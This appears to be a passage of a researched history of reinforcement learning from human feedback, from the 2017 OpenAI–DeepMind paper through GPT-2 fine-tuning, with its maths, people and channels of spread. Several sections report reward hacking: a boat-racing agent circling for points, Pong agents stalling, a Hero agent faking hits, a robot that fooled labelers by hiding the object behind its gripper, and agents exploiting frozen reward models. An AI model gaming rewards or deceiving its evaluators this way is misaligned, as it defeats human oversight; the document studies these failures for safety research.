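# How reinforcement learning from human feedback spread from one 2017 paper to every frontier AI lab

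## The method in outline, and how a technique can pass between labs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained by trial and error using the second model's scores. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used video games and simulated robots to show that the method works with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Within about six years, the leading AI labs were using it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

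Four organizations account for most of that spread. OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper together. Google Brain was a second AI research group inside Google, which already owned DeepMind, and the two groups merged in 2023. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021.

### Three stages

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue a text, which is different from answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after pretraining alone, was given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training stopped after giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

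In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the standard recipe for that further training. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

The method starts with supervised fine-tuning. Labelers, people paid to compare, rate or write outputs for training, write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model trains to imitate them. But imitation doesn't distinguish a serious departure from the example, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different synonym. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already raised this problem for summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It is also usually easier to see which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

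The next stage collects comparisons. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of outputs, which means six comparisons for four outputs and 36 for nine. To make the reward model, the researchers took a copy of the fine-tuned model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred output in each pair the higher number.

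The last step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. InstructGPT's run used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The reward model replaces the labelers at this stage, which makes the method affordable but also creates its main weakness. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, while reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, so with enough steps the policy can end up writing text that no labeler would choose.

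The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Researchers keep a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning. When the policy produces text that the frozen copy would have been unlikely to produce, they deduct from its reward, and the deduction grows with the mismatch. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one narrow kind of output and keeps its outputs close to the kind the reward model has seen. One setting controls the penalty's strength. The policy barely changes if the setting is too high and can exploit the reward model's mistakes if it is too low.

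A lab can then repeat the process, collecting comparisons on the improved policy and training a new reward model on them. Lambert describes RLHF today as part of a longer process called post-training, but these stages are still the place to start.

### From comparisons to a score

Labelers supply choices and reinforcement learning needs numbers. To get from one to the other, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. Suppose every output has a score, r. The probability that a labeler prefers output A to output B then depends only on the gap between their scores:

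P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

In this example, the reward model has scored A one point above B. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the rule gives 1/1.37, or 73%, as the chance that the labeler picks A. Training uses a log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeler chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeler chose B. To reduce the loss, training widens the gap between the scores slightly after a choice of A. After a choice of B it narrows the gap, and the adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong.

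Very large gaps can lead to large losses, because labelers disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). If the model scores A five points above B and a labeler prefers B, the loss is about 5.

This rule uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing without another score to compare it with. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device, to be judged partly by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged 0.

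### Four channels

A lab that wants to use this method needs working code, a supply of comparisons and some sense of what tends to go wrong, as well as the equations. It can get these when a researcher joins from another lab, when its researchers work with people at other labs or read each other's drafts, when another lab publishes papers, code or datasets, or when it hires the same labeling firms as other labs.

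Job changes are the easiest to trace, because researchers sign papers with an affiliation. The 2017 paper lists Jan Leike at DeepMind, and he was later one of two team leads on InstructGPT at OpenAI. According to a note on the InstructGPT paper, two of its authors had since left OpenAI, Amanda Askell for Anthropic and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center.

An author list can mislead about who did the work. The paper by Stiennon and colleagues has nine authors, and a footnote marks all except Alec Radford and Dario Amodei as part of the project team. Amodei went on to run Anthropic, so it matters whether he worked on the method daily or did something more like sponsorship, and the list doesn't show which. Name order is also unreliable, because the team randomized the order of four authors, including Nisan Stiennon, according to the same footnote. Contribution statements are much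 better evidence where they exist.

Joint work is easy to see when it produces a joint paper. On the 2017 paper, two authors gave OpenAI addresses, three gave DeepMind addresses, and Tom Brown gave a personal email. Reading a colleague's draft is harder to trace, and may leave only a line of thanks or someone's recollection years later. First-hand accounts can supply what no document records, though people may misjudge their own importance. Dates are a useful check, because if a lab was using a design before the paper describing it came out, the published paper was not the source.

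Publication leaves the most evidence, but that evidence is the hardest to weigh. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons and code for running their smaller models, about as much as any lab gave away in those years. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, working from Hugging Face, the Mila institute in Montreal and elsewhere, used the paper, code and data to rebuild the summarization system, as they describe in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). Their larger models beat the smaller one OpenAI had released, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

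Published material can be enough to reproduce the technique, but this reproduction came three and a half years after the original, and OpenAI had already paid for the comparisons. Huang and colleagues also list more than 20 implementation details that a newcomer would have to get right. When a post is too long for the model, for instance, the code drops the last paragraph instead of cutting off mid-sentence. The symbol that ends a summary has to differ from the filler that pads out short ones, or the model may never learn to stop. The original paper gave the wrong formula for the reward model's starting weights, and only the code had the right one. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reward models mostly stayed private.

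Citations can show that a lab learned from a paper, but some are much stronger evidence than others. Ouyang and colleagues write that their methodology "follows that of" OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers, which directly states where their method came from. They also list earlier work on human feedback in dialogue, translation, story generation and other areas. A mention in that list shows little more than that they knew of the work or cited it as a courtesy.

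A shared design choice is good evidence that a technique passed between labs, provided the choice is unusual. Two labs that use the Bradley–Terry rule may each have taken it from statistics. A connection is more likely if both shift their scores so that human-written examples average zero, as the teams behind OpenAI's 2020 and 2022 papers did. Whole ideas can also arise independently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits two groups with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning, the direct ancestor of RLHF, in 2011. It also notes that the name RLHF came into use only later, so a search for the phrase will miss the early papers.

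Labeling firms are a channel between labs that people tend to forget. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge; Ouyang and colleagues also used Upwork and Scale. By 2026 the suppliers were large and their customers overlapped. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese news report, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clients of Mercor, a San Francisco firm with revenue of $614 million in the first half of that year. The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is looking for more Chinese customers.

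This channel might pass on practical knowledge about how to word the instructions, how to lay out the screen, and which labelers are good. Lambert describes buyer and vendor agreeing on intricate instructions and then spending the first weeks of a contract on calibration. A vendor that had done this for one lab probably wouldn't start from nothing with the next. This is an inference, because a shared vendor shows only that a route existed, and we can't tell from a customer list what knowledge, if any, the vendor passed on.

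### Sorting the steps

With evidence this uneven, it helps to fix the categories before looking at any particular lab.

A step is person-borne when someone who had worked on the method elsewhere took a documented leading part in a lab's adoption of it. A signed paper with a stated role would be enough to establish the earlier work. Establishing the leading part requires something like a team-lead credit or a first-hand account, because employment at the lab alone does not show it.

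A step is paper-borne when nobody has identified such a person and the lab's own documents point to published papers, code or data. The step from earlier research to the 2017 paper fits this definition. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and coauthors, from 2012 and 2014, and Akrour is not among the 2017 authors. This classification is always the less secure of the two because it rests partly on the lack of an identified person, and a single memoir or contribution statement could overturn it.

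Some steps are mixed, meaning that an experienced person took a leading part and the lab says it also relied on material others had published. The rest are undetermined. These include steps by labs that publish almost nothing about their training, since a lack of publications isn't evidence that a lab just read the papers.

Author overlap helps with the sorting. It is the number of a paper's authors who had already signed at least one of three papers: the joint paper of 2017, OpenAI's 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences, and its 2020 paper on summarization. For InstructGPT the overlap is five out of twenty (Ouyang, Wu, Lowe, Christiano and Leike). That looks low for a lab building on its own work, but the five include the first two names on the paper and both team leads.

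## 2017: DeepMind and OpenAI train agents from human comparisons

Researchers had been training agents from human judgments for at least eight years when DeepMind and OpenAI took up the idea. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent act and rates its behavior. The agent uses the ratings to learn a reward function, which gives events the numerical score that reinforcement learning maximizes. Christiano and colleagues note that people had used TAMER only on tasks that an agent can learn orders of magnitude faster than the tasks Christiano's team wanted to tackle.

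The 2017 paper follows the basic approach of Riad Akrour and his coauthors, who asked labelers to compare whole trajectories, or complete attempts at a task, instead of giving ratings. The tasks were small, and Akrour's team assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used shorter segments in 2012, and the 2017 paper closely follows their way of asking for feedback. But in their experiments a statistical model gave the answers instead of people, so it wasn't clear that the method would work with human feedback.

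Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. Some earlier systems learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which rules out most Atari games. The team had to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. Having people compare short clips helped a great deal, and the team gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much human time.

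### Why two labs wrote one paper

Either lab could probably have done this work alone. First-hand accounts from both suggest that personal ties, a wish to cooperate, and an interest in the same problems brought them together.

Several of those problems appear in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Amodei was at Google when he worked on it, and the paper had no DeepMind authors. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, one recalls talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper, and calls the effort almost a political project. Many researchers didn't take AI safety seriously at the time. The paper was meant to get credible people at several institutions to agree on a list of problems that others could study with existing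 systems.

Amodei explained two of the problems, reward hacking and scalable supervision, to Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Reward hacking happens when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Amodei had seen it in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race. The problem of scalable supervision is that a person doesn't have time to judge everything an agent does.

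Amodei said the 2017 paper works on both problems. If people's choices define the goal, nobody has to write it down as a formula, and a reward model can extend a few thousand judgments to millions of actions. He was already thinking beyond games, and his examples of goals too complicated to program were carrying on a conversation and being a good personal assistant. The published notes *Conversation with Dario Amodei* also record his worry that machine learning would get far ahead at prediction and action while people still had little practice at specifying complex goals.

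Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, and TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* gives his title as Team Lead for Safety Research. A year later, the safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, who was new to OpenAI, with a third person due within weeks. Christiano later said he had considered a version of the project in which a program would answer the comparisons instead of human labelers. Amodei, who was his manager, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

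At DeepMind, Jan Leike had only recently turned from theory to experiments. His doctorate was on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he says DeepMind's results on Atari games and Go convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. There was very little theory about it, so he began running experiments.

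When Wiblin asked how AI organizations could avoid an arms race, Amodei answered that the joint work was partly meant to get them to work together. He and some of DeepMind's founders had known each other for a while, and he thought that friendships and shared projects made conflict between labs less likely. One of those founders, Shane Legg, co-authored the paper. Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that the two labs had just started collaborating on technical safety, that follow-up work was in progress, and that he wanted them to work together more closely.

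### Three processes at once

The 2017 algorithm ran three processes in parallel, without waiting for any of them to finish, whereas InstructGPT's training five years later ran in stages.

In one process, the policy played the game or moved the simulated robot, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from the reward model (called the "reward predictor" in the paper). In another, a program sent a labeler pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior. The labeler could choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded pairs the labeler couldn't judge. Meanwhile, the reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

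The labeler judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore scores each step, and the score of a clip is the sum:

R(clip) = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(o_k, a_k)

Here o is what the agent observes at each step, and a is the action it takes. The Bradley–Terry rule predicts the labeler's choice from the gap between the two sums. An Atari clip has 25 steps, and a single judgment doesn't show which of them mattered. But from thousands of judgments on different clips, the reward model can learn to tell good steps from bad ones.

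The authors adjusted the Bradley–Terry rule to allow for mistakes. Under the plain rule, a labeler almost never makes the wrong choice when the gap is large, but real people slip occasionally however obvious the answer is. The authors assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. If P is the plain rule's prediction, the adjusted one is

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

When a labeler picks a clip that the reward model scored five points lower than the other, this cuts the loss from about 5 to about 2.9. The loss can never exceed 3, so a single labeling mistake has less effect on the reward model.

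The reward model was usually an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The reward was the average of their normalized scores. The team also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the labelers. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip the labeler would prefer, and sent on the pairs where the predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation of choosing the pairs whose labels would be most useful. In some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

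The researchers used two existing reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C (advantage actor-critic) for the Atari games and TRPO (trust region policy optimization) for the simulated robots. The reward model changed throughout training, so the same action could earn a different reward an hour later, and they chose algorithms they expected to handle this.

In a robot run, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. Labelers then compared clips less often as training went on, though the rate never fell to zero. In the Atari runs, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so it gave enough weight to situations the agent had just begun to reach.

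### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The team wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guide to the goal, so they removed other clues. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also kept the robot simulations running after a robot fell over, because an agent can learn that falling is bad just from the simulation ending.

The labelers were contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they could see. Before labeling an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They took an average of three to five seconds per answer.

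The eight robot tasks included making a four-legged "ant" walk and keeping a pendulum upright. On all eight, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. To measure the effect of human error, the runs were repeated with synthetic labels, for which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective.

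Two of the robot results were unexpectedly good. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the reward model also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. On the ant task, human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones. The researchers had asked labelers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this worked better than the bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward formula.

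These results are encouraging but based on limited evidence. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five. One of the researchers labeled the comparisons for two of the eight tasks because time was short. The true rewards were simple formulas, and the researchers acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks.

Atari was a harder test, and the results on the seven games were mixed. Each human-feedback run used 5,500 comparisons. By a rough calculation, the clips covered at most about 0.6% of the 50 million steps in a run. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or approached the performance of agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels got near that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot without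 reaching it. Human labels generally did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse.

With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. The paper suggests that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, also lists Breakout among the games where the system "failed to work at all", a harsher verdict than the paper's.

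Human labels helped most on Enduro, a driving game in which the player overtakes other cars. At first, an agent acts at random and rarely overtakes a car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. Labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed the same algorithm trained on the game's score.

All of these tasks already had a reward function, which made it possible to measure how well the system worked, but it was built for tasks without one. The researchers also used it to teach three behaviors that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, from about 900 comparisons in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of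 passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compares the backflip learned from human feedback with one trained on a reward formula that the team spent two hours writing by hand. The formula worked, but it produced a much less elegant backflip. The comparison slightly favors human feedback, because the researchers did the labeling themselves for all three new behaviors. DeepMind's announcement gives the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach, but the paper doesn't support that claim.

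Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in labeling. With costs this low, there was little reason to reduce the number of labels much further.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested whether comparisons were the right thing to ask for. The team trained one version of the reward model on the true total reward of each clip, as if a labeler could score clips perfectly. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons also had a practical advantage, as the team found that people judge much more consistently when they compare clips than when they score them. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have taken far more comparisons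 to reach the same results. With very short clips, labelers spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the team chose the shortest length at which this stopped being a problem.

### Endless rallies and a fake grasp

To find out which parts of the algorithm mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained with synthetic labels. In one test, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training, and the agents did badly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

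In this test, the agent had moved on to situations that didn't come up in the early clips, and the reward model was unreliable there. Labeler error can't explain the result, because all the labels were correct. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks don't detect when an input is unlike anything in their training data, and produce confident outputs anyway. He thought a mechanism for detecting unfamiliar inputs might help, but the team hadn't tried one.

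Leike's group at DeepMind kept running into the same problem. He told the Future of Life Institute about an agent playing the Atari game Hero, where shooting a spider earns points. The agent learned to stand close to the spider, start to fire and then turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model gave it credit for a hit that seemed about to happen, and because the spider survived, the agent could keep repeating the trick. A labeler who is still giving feedback can fix this, because a few comparisons that include the trick are enough to lower its score.

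Continued labeling was especially important in 2017 because the algorithm had no KL penalty to keep the agents close to a starting model. The Atari and robot agents started from random behavior, so keeping them close to it would have made no sense.

OpenAI described the other well-known failure in the announcement, not in the paper. The researchers were training a simulated robot to grasp objects, and labelers judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labelers judge depth.

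More frequent labeling wouldn't have helped with the gripper, because the labelers themselves believed that the robot had grasped the object, and new comparisons would have reinforced the mistake. Unlike in Pong, where the reward model was wrong about what a labeler would prefer, here it could have predicted the labelers perfectly and still rewarded the trick. The fix had to make the labelers' judgments more accurate, which gets harder as the work gets harder to check. White lines are enough for a gripper, but there's no equally simple aid for someone judging a long answer on a subject they don't know.

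### The people who had built it

DeepMind announced the results on June 12, 2017, and OpenAI followed the next day. The six authors were Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI; Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind; and Tom Brown. The version published at the NIPS machine learning conference that December lists Brown at Google Brain, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

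The paper has no contribution statement, but its instructions tell labelers who run out of clips to contact "@tom" on Slack, so Brown was probably running the labeling day to day. This fits a story that one speaker, apparently Brown, tells in the conversation among Anthropic's founders. He wanted to work on AI safety in 2016 but worried that he wasn't good enough at math, and people at OpenAI told him that he could help as an engineer.

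Some people besides the six authors also knew about the method. OpenAI's announcement credits Alex Ray, who isn't an author of the paper, alongside Amodei and Christiano. The paper's acknowledgments list nine people who read drafts. Two of them, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, had coauthored one of the earlier studies the paper cites on learning from human ratings.

OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method together, so neither had to adopt it from the other. OpenAI's account has sometimes left out DeepMind. Years later, when Kara Manke of UC Berkeley asked John Schulman where the idea of using RLHF for ChatGPT came from, he named the 2017 paper as the first version that looked like current practice and called it a paper from OpenAI, though half its authors worked at DeepMind.

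The paper was public and unusually complete. Its appendices give the network sizes, learning rates, labeling schedule and full instructions to labelers. But Amodei told Wiblin that machine learning researchers have a lot of hidden knowledge, which they tell each other and find hard to express in papers. Some of the people with that knowledge later helped found Anthropic, as Amodei says in Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. At the end of 2017, the people who wrote the paper were at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain.

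## 2018 to 2019: from games to language models

In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI said that it and DeepMind planned to keep collaborating on long-term AI safety, and the two labs published another joint paper in November 2018. By the end of 2019, though, DeepMind was still using human feedback for agents that act in an environment, while OpenAI had applied the method to a language model.

### Expert play as a head start

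*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that starts with random moves sees very little of a difficult game, so its clips all look alike and a labeler's choices between them provide almost no information. Comparisons are also slow, since a person supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

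Four of the six authors, Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind. The other two, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, were at OpenAI. Leike, Legg and Amodei had also co-written the 2017 paper. Irving later moved to DeepMind, and Pohlen later co-founded xAI.

The team gave the agent recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games, with three to nine episodes per game. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings. Training then went much as it had in 2017, with 500 comparisons before the main run and up to 6,300 more during it. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and labeling the expert's as better.

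Agents trained on demonstrations and only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Agents were also reported to be "superhuman" at Pong and Enduro, but they were compared with a weak human player, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

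Most of the labels were synthetic. Labels from contractors worked about as well on most games, but clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Part of the gap came from random mistakes in 5% to 10% of the contractors' labels. The contractors also tried to help by rewarding apparent progress, even when it didn't match the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler penalized deaths, which the score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and so sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In 2017, rewarding apparent progress had helped on Enduro.

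The team then tested how far they could trust a finished reward model. They froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, even though a frozen reward model should have been easier to learn from than one still being trained. The agents exploited flaws in the reward model, so its scores kept rising while the game scores collapsed.

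Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when people had stopped providing new labels. The 2017 experiments had also produced poor results when people provided all the labels at the start. Both findings suggest a risk in the later InstructGPT recipe, which trains the policy against a frozen reward model.

### DeepMind's plan for tasks people can't judge

In the same month, DeepMind's safety researchers proposed a direction for this work in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018). Their plan centered on training agents with a learned reward, which they call reward modeling. All six authors listed DeepMind as their affiliation, though David Krueger was an intern from Mila. Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic had also co-written the 2017 paper.

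The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The authors note that the second assumption can fail for a bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to judge as to work out. They argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

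"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling for results that are too long or too technical for people to evaluate unaided. People first train an agent on a simpler task, then use it to help them judge the next agent, which can in turn help them judge a harder task. In the paper's main example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would be slow and expensive, so helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. People train the helpers with reward modeling too, and each helper's task is easier than writing the novel.

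"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" supports this with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. Plain reward modeling is similar because one party proposes and another checks. Each extra layer of helpers corresponds to a harder class of problem. The analogy does not address whether the helpers are reliable, and the paper leaves open whether their mistakes would grow from one layer to the next. Another risk is that nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, which the novelist may then take in any direction.

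Some of this came from OpenAI. The labs still shared ideas through papers and blog posts, even as their experiments diverged. Leike and colleagues credit the complexity analogy to a 2018 paper by Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei. They call their proposal an instance of iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for building strong AI systems from weaker ones that people can supervise. When Vika (2018) shared the plan on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, the commenter Wei Dai asked whether it was a subset of Christiano's agenda and noted that Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively.

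Language was only a small part of DeepMind's plan. It was one of ten approaches to explore, mainly as a way for people to give instructions and feedback. Another was to pretrain on video and prose that people had already produced, because this material contains a lot of information about human intentions. OpenAI did something close to that next, but DeepMind didn't propose starting from a language model.

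DeepMind continued to experiment with agents for another year. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) dealt with agents that don't yet know which situations are unsafe, such as a robot that might drive into a ditch. It proposed that the agent learn from people's feedback on hypothetical behavior, so that it wouldn't have to try anything dangerous.

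### GPT-2 and a four-way choice

Safety was also OpenAI's reason for turning to language. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". People express complicated values in words. Amplification needs language, and so does debate, another OpenAI proposal, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. DeepMind's plot-summarizing helpers would need it too.

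*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiments. All eight authors were at OpenAI, and three of them had co-written the 2017 paper: Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, who had returned from Google Brain. Amodei, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu had also co-written the paper that introduced GPT-2, the language model used in the experiments. The project therefore joined two groups that already worked in the same building, one that knew how to train models from human comparisons and one that knew how to build language models.

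The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

Labelers hired through Scale AI saw four outputs for the same text and picked the best one. Showing four at once spreads the cost of reading the text over more options. The reward model, a copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer, gave each output a score r. Its prediction of the choice extends the Bradley–Terry rule to four options:

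P(labeler picks output 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

If one output scores one point higher than three others with equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeler picks it is 48%. With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

An earlier version of the project asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the model improved. Someone who always answered 7 or 8 could also pass the quality checks. Choosing the best of four avoided these problems but was still hard to do consistently. Two of the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and they agreed with the labelers around 40% of the time.

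### The KL penalty

For the reinforcement learning stage, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for an output, π is the probability the policy being trained gives to that output, and ρ is the probability the original model gives to it. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence.

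In an example with β set to 0.1, answer A scores 2.0 with the reward model and has a log ratio of 10, so the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write it as the original model was. Answer B scores 1.5 but has a log ratio of 2, so the policy is about 7 times as likely to write it.

- A: 2.0 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.0
- B: 1.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.3

The researchers set β to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At 0.1, B wins, although the reward model scores A higher. At 0.03, A wins, netting 1.7 to B's 1.44. The two tie at a β of 0.0625, and B wins above that.

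The formula also determines what the best possible policy looks like:

π_best ∝ ρ × exp(r/β)

The best policy is the original model with its probabilities reweighted. At a β of 0.1, an answer that scores half a point more than another becomes about 150 times more likely relative to the other. At 0.03, the factor is about 17 million, so a small error in the reward model can have an enormous effect. In practice, PPO fell short of the best policy after a normal run of 2 million outputs and came closer with more training.

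On the book passages, labelers judged only how happy or vivid a continuation was, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. When they trained a model to maximize a sentiment classifier's score without the penalty, it wrote things like "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

For these tasks, the researchers adjusted β during training because runs with the same setting could drift very different distances from the original model. A controller raised β when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the policy had moved too little.

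### Summaries that copied

The style tasks needed little data. Labelers preferred continuations from a model tuned on 5,000 four-way comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. For cheerfulness, labelers also preferred the tuned model 77% of the time to one trained against an existing sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews, which suggests that the human judgments captured something the classifier did not.

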